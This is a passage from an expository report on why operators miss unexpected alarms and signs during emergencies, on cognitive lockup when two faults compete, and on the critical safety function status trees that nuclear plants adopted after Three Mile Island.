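The separate body of data came from 25 studies in realistic flight simulators that Wickens and colleagues pooled. In each study, something unexpected appeared, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light. Averaged across conditions, pilots failed to detect 32 per cent of these events.

| Event | Condition | Missed | Comparison | Missed |
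|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | First surprise of the experiment | 50% | Later surprise | 23% |
| In the cockpit | First surprise of the experiment | 41% | Later surprise | 41% |
| Outside, first surprise | Flight path drawn as a tunnel | 55% | No tunnel | 33% |
| Outside the window | Head-up display | 36% | No head-up display | 27% |
| In the cockpit | Head-up display | 46% | No head-up display | 51% |

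A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, so that the pilot can read it while facing forward. Pilots using one missed more events outside the window, even though the display was supposed to help them keep looking there. The small difference for events in the cockpit could easily be due to chance.

After the first surprise in an experiment, pilots know that odd things can happen, and they miss fewer than half as many events outside the window. Part of this difference arises because more of the first-surprise studies used the tunnel display. Even so, a drill in which staff face five unexpected faults in a morning probably understates the miss rate, so the result should be based on the first fault.

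How an event's location affects detection is much less settled. In the journal paper, pilots missed 39 per cent of events in the cockpit and 29 per cent of those outside. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper by largely the same team, pooled a somewhat different set of studies and reported that pilots missed 19 per cent in the cockpit and 55 per cent outside. These averages are too inconsistent to support a choice between a panel and a window.

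The figures also don't measure how often pilots miss a second anomaly, since the team did not select studies in which the pilot was already handling a fault. The team had planned to include accident reports, but found that in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots eventually detected the problem. Flight 401 fits that pattern. In a real cockpit, the danger is usually that pilots notice the problem too late.

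The tunnel result seems to contradict Iani and Wickens, whose pilots noticed a change in the weather more often with a tunnel. The position of the sign probably explains the difference, because a compelling display can help people notice what is on it and hinder them from noticing anything else. Iani and Wickens showed the weather on a map in the corner of the same display, while the pooled studies used events outside the window that the display did not show. Their tunnel also made flying much easier, reducing the average deviation from the flight path from 203 metres to 15, which may have left pilots with attention to spare.

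### Looking without seeing

In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues tested whether people would notice an unexpected event directly in front of them. Sixty people who were not pilots practised a simplified landing three times at NASA and then flew the last five minutes of an approach. About ten seconds before touchdown, an orange and white truck drove onto the runway ahead. The screens went blank just before landing, and a questionnaire asked participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. Forty-two of the 60 did not report the truck.

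A third of the participants had only watched an automatic landing, a third had steered while automation held the speed, and a third had controlled both. Half of those with partial automation missed the truck, compared with 75 per cent of those with no automation and 85 per cent of those with full automation, who had the least to do.

Everyone then flew the landing again, this time with a light aircraft crossing above the runway. Although they now knew that the experimenters cared about the runway, 30 of the 60 still missed the aircraft. The group with full automation improved most, with its miss rate falling from 85 per cent on the first landing to 45 per cent, while the rate in the group with no automation fell only from 75 per cent to 70. Being told what to look for seems to help people who have attention to spare much more than people who are already fully occupied.

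Seventy per cent is too high a figure for the first landing, though. In *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, Kennedy (2021) rescored the same questionnaires, counting the truck as noticed if the participant had described it anywhere on the form. Misses fell from 42 to 24, or from 70 per cent to 40. The order of the conditions also changed. In the new count, 12 of 20 participants missed the truck with full automation, 8 of 20 with none and 4 of 20 with partial automation, and the only reliable difference was between full and partial. Such a large effect from a change in scoring is a reason to be wary of any single figure for inattentional blindness.

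Even 24 in 60 is a high proportion of people to miss a truck on the runway where they are landing. Kennedy also reviews eye-tracking studies in which people who missed an unexpected object had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it. Eye tracking can therefore identify signs that staff never look at, but it cannot confirm that they noticed the signs they did look at.

Medical staff miss things in the same way. When Greig, Higham and Nobre (2014) showed clinicians a video of a resuscitation, some failed to notice important events. Viewers have no patient to treat, which should make noticing easier, but they can't move around or turn their heads to check something. The study is good evidence that clinical knowledge does not prevent inattentional blindness, but weaker evidence of how often a working team would miss the same events.

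### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Designers often add a sound because people can hear it whichever way they are facing. This helps, but it is less reliable when people are already dealing with another problem. In a flight-simulator experiment, 28 general-aviation pilots each flew two landings on which an alarm sounded. When nothing else was wrong, all 28 noticed the alarm. When they were coping with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can force an aircraft down, 11 of the 28 (39 per cent) did not report the alarm or respond to it properly. The exact 95 per cent interval for that rate is about 22 to 59 per cent.

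This is closer to a second anomaly during an emergency than anything in the pooled studies. It also has the comparison that the nuclear studies lacked, because the same pilots had the same working alarm with and without a first emergency. Order mattered too, as only three of the 11 had flown the quiet landing first and heard the alarm there, and the other eight had met the windshear first. Having heard an alarm recently seems to make it easier to hear under pressure.

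Two smaller experiments had similar results. In one, a landing-gear alarm sounded while 14 pilots were dealing with windshear. Eight did not report the alarm afterwards, and seven of those eight also failed to abandon the landing as they should have. In the other, 13 pilots in a moving simulator had to respond to repeated sounds and missed 58 per cent of them when the flying was hard.

The miss rate can be lower. *Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* reports that participants missed only 4.6 per cent of alarms while directing simulated traffic. Both this experiment and the one with 13 pilots used repeated sounds, so repetition alone can't account for the difference. The tasks also differed in difficulty and in many other ways. A control room could learn very little about its own alarms from either figure.

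When someone on a recording doesn't respond to an alarm, as with the chime on Flight 401, we can't tell whether they heard it and let it pass. Brain recordings can help. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* describes pilots who wore electrodes and responded to alarms while flying a real aircraft. When they missed an alarm, their brain's response between 120 and 230 milliseconds after it began was less well synchronised than when they caught one. That is probably too early for a deliberate decision to ignore the alarm. So in at least some cases, people miss an alarm because they are never aware of the sound.

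*The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness* lists other, more familiar causes of missed alarms: distrust after too many false alarms, sounds so unpleasant that pilots silence them without thinking about what they mean, and hearing damaged by age and noise. All of these can occur in a control room, even without an emergency.

### Limited capacity or narrowing under stress

There are two common explanations for why an emergency would keep people from seeing or hearing something else. The capacity explanation is that noticing uses limited mental resources, and a hard task leaves too few. If so, people should miss more as the task gets harder, whether or not they feel in danger. The stress explanation is that danger narrows attention onto whatever seems most threatening. If so, people should miss more as the stakes rise, even if the task gets no harder. They should also handle the threat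 itself well and mostly miss things away from it.

The windshear experiments can't separate the effects of workload and stress, because handling windshear is both demanding and frightening. Tasks that involve no danger provide better evidence. Kennedy cites an experiment by Cartwright-Finch and Lavie in which 18 of 20 people missed an unexpected object during a demanding task, compared with 9 of 20 during an easier one. The participants had no reason to be afraid, so stress isn't necessary for a large effect.

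Brain imaging also gives some support to the idea that people miss alarms because their capacity is limited. In *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, people flew a difficult simulated course through a series of gates and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm. Two frontal brain regions were more active when people missed an alarm than when they caught one, and these regions were also active when people missed a gate. This suggests a bottleneck that affects both tasks. If attention had simply narrowed onto the flying, missed alarms should have gone with good flying.

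Limited capacity can't fully explain these misses. The participants who watched an automatic landing had the lightest load and missed the truck at least as often as those who flew by hand. Kennedy also found that people with wider pupils, a rough sign of mental effort and arousal, were more likely to see the truck. Among those with usable eye data, the odds of missing it fell by about three quarters with each extra millimetre of pupil width. Evidently, people can miss things because they are too disengaged as well as because they are too busy. Among the 13 pilots in the moving simulator, how readily vision overrode hearing predicted who would miss alarms, but working memory capacity did not. Such a small sample gives a hint at most, but it suggests that what people are looking at can keep them from noticing some sounds before memory is involved.

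A proper test of stress narrowing would raise the danger while keeping the work equally hard, and none of these experiments did that. The capacity explanation has direct support, while narrowing remains plausible but largely untested here. If capacity is the problem, reducing the operator's workload should help wherever the sign is, but if attention has narrowed, the sign has to move to where the operator is already looking. Until narrowing is properly tested, a cautious operation would do both.

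### People who say they saw nothing

A serious objection to the idea of inattentional blindness is that people who say they saw nothing may have seen something. Nartker and colleagues asked participants the standard question of whether they had noticed anything unusual, then made everyone guess about the unexpected object's features, such as which side it had been on. Those who had answered "no" guessed better than chance.

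Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the people who answer "no" to "did you notice anything?" then pick the correct side out of two. Pure guessing would give 50 per cent. If a fraction k of them knew the side and the rest guessed, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.6, so k is 0.2. One person in five may have seen the object but been too unsure to say so, or everyone may have taken in a faint trace of it. Either way, the question underestimates how much people saw, and Kennedy's second reading of the questionnaires suggests the same.

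The objection matters less for warnings than for theories of consciousness, because a crew that only faintly registered a pump alarm and did nothing has still missed it. A control room test should therefore record what people do, and use what they say afterwards only to work out why they did it.

If people do take in part of the information, as the objection holds, a specific question may recover it where a general one fails. "Is anything else wrong?" invites the same cautious "no" as the experimenters' question, whereas answering "What is the seal temperature?" requires someone to look again. The crew of Flight 401 would have had to read the altimeter if the controller had asked them their altitude instead of how things were coming along.

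### Checks for a control room

During an emergency drill, an observer can mark where each person stands, which may not be where they sit on a quiet shift, and measure the angle from there to every sign someone would need to notice. The model used by Gore and colleagues gives its highest effort score to signs 90 degrees or more away. If the operation can record eye movements, the most useful figure is the longest gap between looks at a display. A reading that needs a response within five minutes may get one too late if nobody looks at it for six. Without eye tracking, an observer with a stopwatch can estimate the gap.

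The next step is to look at the sign with the first emergency's lights on. Gore and colleagues rate the salience of a change from 1 (nothing gets brighter) to 4 (repeated flashing). But a flashing light that stands out on a dark panel may be lost among thirty others. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, warn that people may still miss a salient alert, because the task and the surrounding display also affect what they notice. One easy test is to photograph the boards at the height of a simulated emergency. If a colleague who knows the plant can't find the second anomaly in the photograph within a few seconds, a busy operator probably won't either.

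An urgent sign should reach people through more than one sense. In the experiment by Iani and Wickens, adding a spoken warning raised the share of pilots who noticed the weather change by 40 percentage points with either display. The share who stayed on the riskier path fell from 75 to 45 per cent, and the warning did not measurably disturb their flying. Unlike a chime, it also told them what was wrong. But *Executive Control* notes that sounds don't always interrupt better than sights, particularly when the sight is already in the centre of view, and the windshear results are a good reason not to rely on sound alone.

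The sound also needs to be tested in the room with other alarms going, telephones ringing and people talking. The listeners should include someone with ordinary age-related hearing loss. *Busy and confused?* describes an experiment in which 60 people flew a simulated task while listening for one, two or three different tones. It cites evidence that heavy mental load and a complicated mixture of alerts can each stop people reacting to a sound. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports that people under high workload are more likely to notice alarms that sound rough and harsh. Roughness is worth trying for one or two alarms, though it would presumably lose its effect if every alarm had it. The number of alarms and their order of priority should be decided when designing the alarm system as a whole.

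The last check is how often staff have met the sign before. The logs can be used to find when each critical alarm last sounded for a real reason. If an alarm never has, staff will probably respond to it as pilots did to a first surprise. Playing the alarm at the start of a shift and explaining what it means might help, since few of the pilots who had already heard the alarm missed it in windshear. False alarms would also make the sound familiar, but they would teach people to ignore it.

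After these checks, the only way to measure the miss rate is to present the sign, unannounced, to people who are busy with something else, and to count only each person's first trial. If the true miss rate were 10 per cent, 29 people in a row would all catch the sign about one time in twenty, so showing that the rate is below 10 per cent takes at least 29 first trials without a miss. Few control rooms have that many operators. A smaller test can still reveal a bad sign, since three misses among the first five people are reason enough to move the panel or change the sound. Any test also needs to record whether people who noticed the sign acted on it, because some will decide to finish what they are doing first.

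## Checking whether people will leave the first task

Someone who has noticed a second fault still has to stop working on the first one. Cognitive lockup is the tendency to delay switching to the second, and a clearer panel or a louder alarm will do little to reduce it.

### Experiments with two faults

In *Fault Management in Process Control* (1989), Moray and Rotenberg asked people to supervise a simulated thermal-hydraulic system, which moves heat in flowing liquid and had four subsystems. In one scenario, a single subsystem developed a fault. In another, a second subsystem developed a fault before anyone could have dealt with the first. Moray and Rotenberg recorded eye movements and control actions. People turned to the second fault much later than to the first, according to Mioch, Looije and Neerincx in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*.

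Some delay is unavoidable when one person has two faults to fix, so the result doesn't show that anyone was wrong to wait. Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, gave people a way to avoid much of the harm from waiting. Participants supervised four independent subsystems on a ship and had to request information to diagnose each fault. They could also stabilise a new fault to gain more time for the diagnosis. Most didn't do this and worked through the faults in turn, although individuals differed a great deal.

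These participants also tended to stop monitoring while diagnosing, so they may not have seen some of the new faults. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, raises the same doubt about Flight 401, which may be a better example of distraction than of lockup.

*Sticking to plans* (Meij, 2004) separated noticing from acting more clearly. Participants watched for fires on a simulated ship, clicked on each fire to show they had detected it, then worked out how to treat it. They detected the second fire but left it until they had put out the first.

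Schreuder and Mioch, in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, used the same kind of task with 46 people, mostly students and research staff. To find the right treatment for an ordinary fire, participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions and waited four seconds for each answer. In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out after the participant had asked either one question or three. Participants earned one point for putting out an ordinary fire and three for an urgent one, and lost the same number if the fire burned down. The urgent fire always burned down if the participant finished treating the ordinary one first.

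Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 11 per cent of scenarios when the urgent fire appeared after one question, and in 43 per cent when it appeared after three. They met every condition twice, and overall they finished the ordinary fire first 34 per cent of the time on the first encounter and 21 per cent on the second, but they were still much more likely to stay with it when they were close to the end.

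Schreuder and Mioch also varied the time available for the ordinary fire. Some scenarios allowed 55 seconds, which was plenty, and others allowed 20 or 25, which was barely enough. This made no measurable difference to how often people stayed, even though with 55 seconds a participant could leave the ordinary fire, put out the urgent one and come back, for four points. Finishing the ordinary fire first could not earn more than that, however long the urgent fire lasted.

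With 25 seconds and one question left, participants who left would lose the ordinary fire and end with two points. Those who stayed would earn four points if they could still save the urgent fire and lose two if they couldn't. Staying was worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of saving both above two in three, and the screen did not show how long the urgent fire would last. So people who were weighing the points should have stayed more often when time was short. Participants stayed about equally often whether or not time was short, which is good evidence that they were responding to how close they were to finishing the task.

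The reaction times are harder to interpret. Participants took 1.1 seconds on average to start on the first fire, but 4.1 seconds to switch to the urgent fire if they had asked one question and 5.9 seconds if they had asked three. The controls locked for four seconds while the system answered a question about an ordinary fire, so some of the increase from 1.1 to 4.1 seconds may be time spent waiting. The additional 1.8 seconds among those who had asked three questions is more likely to reflect reluctance to leave the first fire.

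In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Jipp (2016) had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory*, they were students aged 18 to 39, and the autopilot failed first and an engine second. The participants reacted more slowly to the second failure. But if the autopilot always failed first, some of the delay may have occurred because the engine failure was harder to spot or handle. Timing reactions to the same engine failure with and without an earlier autopilot failure would avoid this problem.

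### A limit of capacity or a bias in deciding

Meij asks in a subtitle whether lockup is a "capacity limitation or decision-making bias". If it is a capacity limitation, working on the first fault uses up the mental resources a person needs to take in the second fault and plan a response. If it is a decision-making bias, the person takes in the second fault and could switch, but gives too much weight to finishing the first. Mioch and colleagues report that Moray and Rotenberg blamed limited capacity, but Schreuder and Mioch write that Moray and Rotenberg gave no explanation.

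The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the task or compares different people.

| Comparison | If capacity is the limit | If the decision is biased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault harder to diagnose | More lockup | Little change | Little change (Meij) |
| First task nearly finished | Little change | More lockup | More lockup (Schreuder and Mioch) |
| Benefit of switching more obvious | Little change | Less lockup | Less, but still some (Meij) |
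| Person has better working memory | Faster, mainly on the second fault | Little change | Faster, mainly on the second fault (Jipp) |

Three of the four results favour bias, and so does the fact that Meij's participants had detected the fire they were neglecting. But nearness to completion is an imperfect test. Someone who has asked three questions may be keeping three answers in mind and could forget them by leaving. Similarly, people with a good memory may be more willing to leave a task because they expect to find their place again. In both cases, limited capacity would affect the decision by giving people more to lose by switching.

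Evidence from a more realistic setting suggests a larger role for capacity. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* describes an experiment that measured how long 16 pilots in a high-fidelity flight simulator took to start on a new, high-priority task. The results suggest that time pressure, a larger number of tasks and the effort these demand all make lockup more likely. The sample was small, but the pilots' work was much closer to an emergency than answering four questions about a fire.

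Heavy load can also make people switch tasks too often. In experiments on ship emergencies by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006), which Schreuder and Mioch review, overloaded participants switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required. Telling staff only to be quicker to switch could make this worse.

The effect of past effort is still unexplained. Meij found that people who had put a lot of effort into a task were more likely to stay if it was nearly finished and more likely to leave if it wasn't. Reluctance to waste that effort would, by itself, make them stay in both cases. He suggested that having put in a lot of effort made people feel short of time, but Schreuder and Mioch varied time pressure directly and did not find the pattern he expected.

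Bias is probably the better explanation when the second fault is obvious and the response is simple. Capacity is likely to matter more in a control room where several things need thought at once. Schreuder and Mioch conclude that cockpits need decision aids more than tools that reduce workload, but the results from the 16 pilots are a good reason to want both.

### Models of when people switch

Mioch and colleagues built lockup into a computer model of a pilot. Each of the pilot's goals has a priority, which rises the longer the goal waits. A new goal takes over only when its priority exceeds that of the current goal by more than a switching cost:

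switching cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time the current task needs divided by the time available, and values below 0.75 count as zero. In an invented example with a starting cost of 5, the switching cost is 5 when there is one active goal and no hurry. With three active goals and a current task that needs eight of the ten minutes available, it rises to 5 × (0.8 + 3), or 19. The simulated pilot therefore becomes harder to interrupt as more things need attention. The model fits the flight-simulator results better than the ship-fire results, where time pressure made no difference.

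*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) describes the Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model, in which a person with too much to do repeatedly chooses between staying with the current task and switching to another. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient.

The model's best-supported estimate is of people's general preference for staying with their current task. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from laboratory studies and found that people stayed about 60 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 62. In many of these studies, researchers told participants to do two tasks equally often and in random order, so they should have switched half the time.

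A 60 per cent preference for staying is far too weak to explain why a crew works on one fault for several minutes. In the model, a person chooses again about every 0.7 seconds, so the chance of staying for seven seconds would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of staying for a minute, they would have to choose to stay about 99 per cent of the time. Something about the first task must make it much harder to leave than the average laboratory task, but Wickens and colleagues had too few studies to reliably weight most of the possible reasons. They also lacked data on whether people stay because they have almost finished, the effect that stands out in the ship-fire experiments.

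The most worrying findings for an emergency suggest that people can know one task matters more and still do another. In experiments by Gutzwiller that Wickens and colleagues cite, participants juggling four tasks chose an easy, salient task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested the model in a spacecraft simulation. Participants operated a robotic arm with an imaginary astronaut attached while they looked after the cabin's air supply. They had to stop the arm before giving the air supply more than a glance. A decision aid helped them diagnose air-supply faults for six trials but gave no help on the seventh. Diagnosis was harder without the aid and held people's attention longer. Among participants whose arm had an autopilot, the share of time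 spent looking at the air-supply display during a fault rose from 73 to 83 per cent.

In the original model, difficulty made a task less attractive. The researchers reversed this effect and removed priority, and the revised model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation across eight conditions. Because they made these changes after seeing the eight results, the close fit is weak evidence that the model would predict the result of a new condition. The experiment also can't show that priority has little effect, because the instructions gave both tasks equal importance.

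Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, treat difficulty as making people less likely to take up a task, but also less likely to leave it once they have started. Meij found no such effect of difficulty with his fires. People may be reluctant to leave a hard task because a half-finished diagnosis of a complicated fault exists mostly in the operator's memory, so leaving it means losing more work. If so, operators are least likely to switch to a second fault when both faults are hard.

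### Whether staying is a mistake

In all these experiments, some amount of switching counts as correct, and a simple calculation shows what that amount depends on. Suppose task A causes 10 units of damage a minute until someone finishes it, which will take five more minutes. Task B causes 40 units a minute and will take ten minutes. One person has to do both.

If the person deals with A first, A lasts 5 minutes and causes a loss of 10 × 5 = 50. B lasts 15 minutes and causes a loss of 600, for a total of 650. If the person deals with B first, B causes a loss of 400 and A, which now lasts 15 minutes, causes a loss of 150, for a total of 550. Switching to B reduces the total loss by 100.

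Suppose that interrupting A takes two extra minutes, to leave it in a safe state and resume it later. For simplicity, count both minutes before B starts. B then lasts 12 minutes and costs 480, while A lasts 17 and costs 170. The total is 650, the same as for doing A first, so the two extra minutes remove the whole advantage of switching.

Being close to the end of A matters even more. With one minute of A left and no switching cost, finishing A first costs 10 + 440 = 450, and doing B first costs 400 + 110 = 510. Staying is now the better choice, even though B is four times as costly per minute. In general, switching pays when

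cost rate of B × (time left on A − switching time) > cost rate of A × (time B needs + switching time)

If switching takes no time, the break-even point in this example is two and a half minutes left on A. Someone who stays to finish a one-minute job may therefore be making a good decision, and an observer who counts every such delay as lockup will overcount lockup.

The calculation assumes the person knows how long A will take. That is reasonable for a checklist with one step left, but much less so for a puzzling fault. If A takes four more minutes instead of the expected one, finishing it first leads to a loss of 600, compared with 540 for switching at the start. An operator who stays with A should therefore set a time to stop and reconsider.

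It also assumes that B gets worse at a steady rate, but many faults have a deadline. In the ship-fire experiment, an urgent fire that appeared late in the first task burned down after 13 seconds, so participants who finished the first task always lost it. One of the American crews had only 75 seconds left when it noticed that its pump seals had lost cooling, so even a one-minute job would probably have taken too long. Finishing a nearly complete task first works well enough when the second problem worsens gradually, but very badly when a delay of a few seconds can destroy a pump.

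A quick action that holds B steady can reduce losses more than getting the order right. Suppose the person with five minutes of A left can spend one minute on B and reduce its losses from 40 a minute to 5. Losses are 50 during that minute, 75 while finishing A with B at the lower rate, and 50 while fixing B. The total is 175, compared with 550 for the better of the two original choices. Participants in the ship-control experiment had a similar action available, but most ignored it. An operation should find out which of its faults have such an action and put it at the start of the procedure.

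### Giving people a reason to switch and a way back

To convey enough urgency to justify leaving the first task, a warning has to state how long the new fault can wait and what will happen after that. "Seal cooling lost, seven minutes to limit" gives the operator this information, while "seal cooling low" leaves a busy person to work it out. Meij's result supports this indirectly, since people locked up less when switching had an obvious benefit. However, he did not compare warning messages, and some people stayed on the first task even when the benefit was obvious.

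EHS Today reports Jipp's related suggestion that automation should rank failures and show the operator the ranking. This would help an operator who can't judge which fault is worse. Schreuder and Mioch caution that people may ignore such advice when they have almost finished the first task, which is when they most need it.

People also need a way to return to the first task. In the example above, cutting the switching time from two minutes to 30 seconds lowers the loss from doing B first from 650 to 575, so switching is worthwhile again. The operator can leave a visible note of the last step completed and the next one due, and leave the equipment in a stable condition. Wickens and colleagues cite a field study by Grundgeiger and colleagues (2010) in which tasks with a visual reminder had a 28 per cent advantage over tasks without one.

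Managers can also make it easier or harder for people to switch tasks. Singh argues that pilots may continue a bad landing if they see diverting to another airport as a failure, and recommends policies that treat diversions and abandoned landings as routine. Singh does not report testing such a policy, but the reasoning applies to any workplace where staff have to explain why they left a job unfinished.

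An operation can test whether its people will leave a task by introducing the same second fault at two points in a drill, early in the first task and one step before its end. Different people should face the fault at each point, because people switch tasks more readily after losing control of an urgent fire. Observers should record when each person notices the fault, first acts on it and returns to the first task. They should also time responses to the same fault with nothing else going on, to learn how much of the delay comes from the fault itself.

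If people notice promptly and delay only when they are nearly finished, the problem is probably their decision about when to switch, and a deadline or a rule about when to stop should help. If they are slow at both points, and slower still as the work gets heavier, they probably have too much to do. Afterwards, the observers should ask each person how long they thought the second fault could wait. Someone who believed it could wait ten minutes when it could wait only two made a sensible choice with bad information, and a better warning would help them more than advice about priorities.

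## Choosing what must be watched throughout an emergency

Someone who is willing to leave the first task still has to know what else to check. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators relied on a misleading reading and turned down the water protecting the reactor core. The nuclear industry responded by deciding in advance which conditions a crew must keep checking in any emergency.

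### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the steam generators at Three Mile Island lost their normal supply of feedwater and the reactor shut down. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but closed valves blocked their lines. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. The crew had no direct indication of the valve's position and believed it had closed. The loss of feedwater was the emergency, and the leak through the relief valve was the second anomaly.

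Pumps automatically began injecting emergency cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed with earlier investigations that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left these pumps on. But the operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. Its water level was rising, and they feared that the coolant system was "going solid", or filling completely with water. According to the Commission, they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered for long periods.

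The falling pressure did not fit their explanation, because it should have risen if the system was filling up. With a leak at the top of the pressurizer, steam forming elsewhere in the system can push water up into the tank, so the level there can be high while the core is running short of water.

The first emergency made the pressurizer level even more misleading. Atomic Insights' *Was Three Mile Island an accident?* quotes the commission's finding that the steam generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds. The reactor coolant then heated up and expanded, which pushed the level higher. Nobody discovered that the emergency feedwater was blocked until eight minutes into the accident.

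Another crew had already seen the same pair of readings. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in which the pressurizer read full while the pressure was very low and still dropping, a combination the operators' training simulator could not produce. These operators also stopped the injection pumps, as their training required. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactor systems, warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. He wrote his memo 13 months before Three Mile Island, but operators received no new instructions.

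The commission judged the crew's training greatly deficient and found the procedures so confusing that operators could read them as telling them to do what the crew did. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* goes further, arguing that training and procedures told the crew to cut the injection in response to the symptoms it saw. On either account, a more attentive crew with the same training and procedures could easily have made the same mistake.

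### From naming the fault to protecting the plant

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes emergency procedures in which operators first diagnose the situation and then select the matching procedure. Westinghouse's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays* calls these event-based procedures and describes them as the most efficient way to recover when the diagnosis is right. A crew that misdiagnoses the situation may carefully follow the wrong procedure.

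The commission found that the industry had thoroughly studied the break of a huge pipe but neglected combinations of minor failures, which are much more likely. Writing a procedure for every combination is impractical. A plant with procedures for 20 single faults would need another 190 to cover every pair, and the crew would still have to recognise which pair it had.

A symptom-based procedure starts from the plant's readings, so crews can use it before anyone knows the cause. "If the water leaving the core is too close to boiling, keep injecting" is the right instruction whether the cause is a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or a broken steam generator tube. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set new requirements for emergency procedures, according to Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*. The Westinghouse Owners Group (1981), which represents companies that run Westinghouse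 reactors, drew up common guidelines. The guidelines kept the event-based procedures but had crews monitor a short set of critical safety functions while following them.

### The functions and their order

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) sets out the method for a plant in Alabama. Six functions protect the three barriers that hold back the radioactive material: the fuel with its metal cladding, the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building.

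| Priority | Function | What must hold | Main readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction stays shut down | Neutron levels and their rate of change |
| 2 | Core cooling | Coolant carries heat away from the fuel | Temperature at the core exit, coolant pressure |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can take that heat | Steam generator levels and pressures, feedwater flow |
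| 4 | Integrity | Cold and pressure do not overstress the reactor vessel | Coolant temperature and pressure |
| 5 | Containment | The building stays sealed and within its limits | Pressure, radiation, water level in the sump |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of coolant is within normal limits | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the vessel |

The functions are ranked outwards from the fuel. Inventory comes last because it covers cases in which there is still enough coolant to cool the core. The Three Mile Island crew acted on the pressurizer level, which belongs only to this lowest function, and protected it at the expense of the second function, core cooling.

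For each function there is a status tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of four colours. Core cooling works like this:

1. If at least five temperature sensors at the core exit read above 1,200°F, the status is red. Requiring five means that a few sensors that have failed high cannot set it off.
2. Otherwise, if the coolant is more than 23°F below its boiling point, the status is green. In harsh conditions inside the containment building, the required margin is much larger.
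3. Otherwise, if at least five sensors read above 700°F, the status is orange.
4. Otherwise it is yellow.

| Colour | Meaning | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The function is in jeopardy | Stops its current recovery procedure immediately and starts the one for restoring this function |
| Orange | A severe challenge | Checks the remaining trees, then leaves the current procedure for the most important orange |
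| Yellow | Not satisfied | Chooses whether to act |
| Green | Satisfied | Continues |

Crews rank problems by colour first, then by the function's position in the list. A red on containment therefore comes before an orange on core cooling, but after a red on core cooling. If a higher-priority problem appears while the crew is restoring one function, the crew switches to it. This written rule addresses cognitive lockup, because operators no longer have to weigh a new fault against a nearly finished job.

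If the Three Mile Island crew had used this tree, core cooling would have turned yellow when the margin to boiling fell below the limit. According to the background document, injection should continue in that condition, but the crew did the opposite. However, a yellow status leaves the decision to the crew, and red comes very late, at 1,200°F at the core exit, when most of the water has already gone. A colour based on the severity of the damage therefore gives less warning than one based on the time remaining.

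At Farley, operators begin checking the trees when they leave the first emergency procedure or reach a step in it that requires the check. By then they have confirmed that the automatic safety systems are working and have attempted a diagnosis. Under several urgent conditions, they can move to a restoration procedure sooner. In the American simulator study, three of the four crews waited for the shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the crew, to confirm that the conditions for the heat-sink procedure were met.

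How often crews check the trees depends on their colours. According to nostem's *OP-AA-101-111-1003 — Use of Procedures*, a page of unofficial exam notes on the Salem plant in New Jersey, crews check continuously when any tree is red or purple (Salem's equivalent of orange). If nothing is worse than yellow, they may check every 10 to 20 minutes. That may be often enough for conditions that worsen slowly, but the pump seals in the American study could have overheated between two checks.

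### Keeping the status in view

A safety parameter display gathers the readings that show whether the plant is safe, so that operators don't have to collect them from around the control room. Farley's version also works through the status trees by computer. Westinghouse designed it with three levels. The first shows the status of all six functions, the second shows the path through each tree, and the third shows the sensor readings behind it. A compact version of the overall status stays on the screen when an operator opens a more detailed page.

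The third level matters because the rules require the crew to verify a red or orange status before switching procedures. With paper trees, an operator who read each meter could see whether it was behaving oddly. Operators can't do this if the computer shows only a colour, so the display has to let them trace the colour back to the sensors. Westinghouse reports that its designers agreed the information was easy to see and understand, but this is weaker evidence than a trial in which crews use the display during an emergency with a failed sensor.

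Pilots have a much shorter rule for the same purpose: fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate. It resembles the ranking of the six functions and is easy to remember under stress. But it does not specify which readings to check, how often, or who should check them. Everyone in the cockpit of Flight 401 could have agreed that altitude came first and still left it unchecked, because nobody had the job of reading it.

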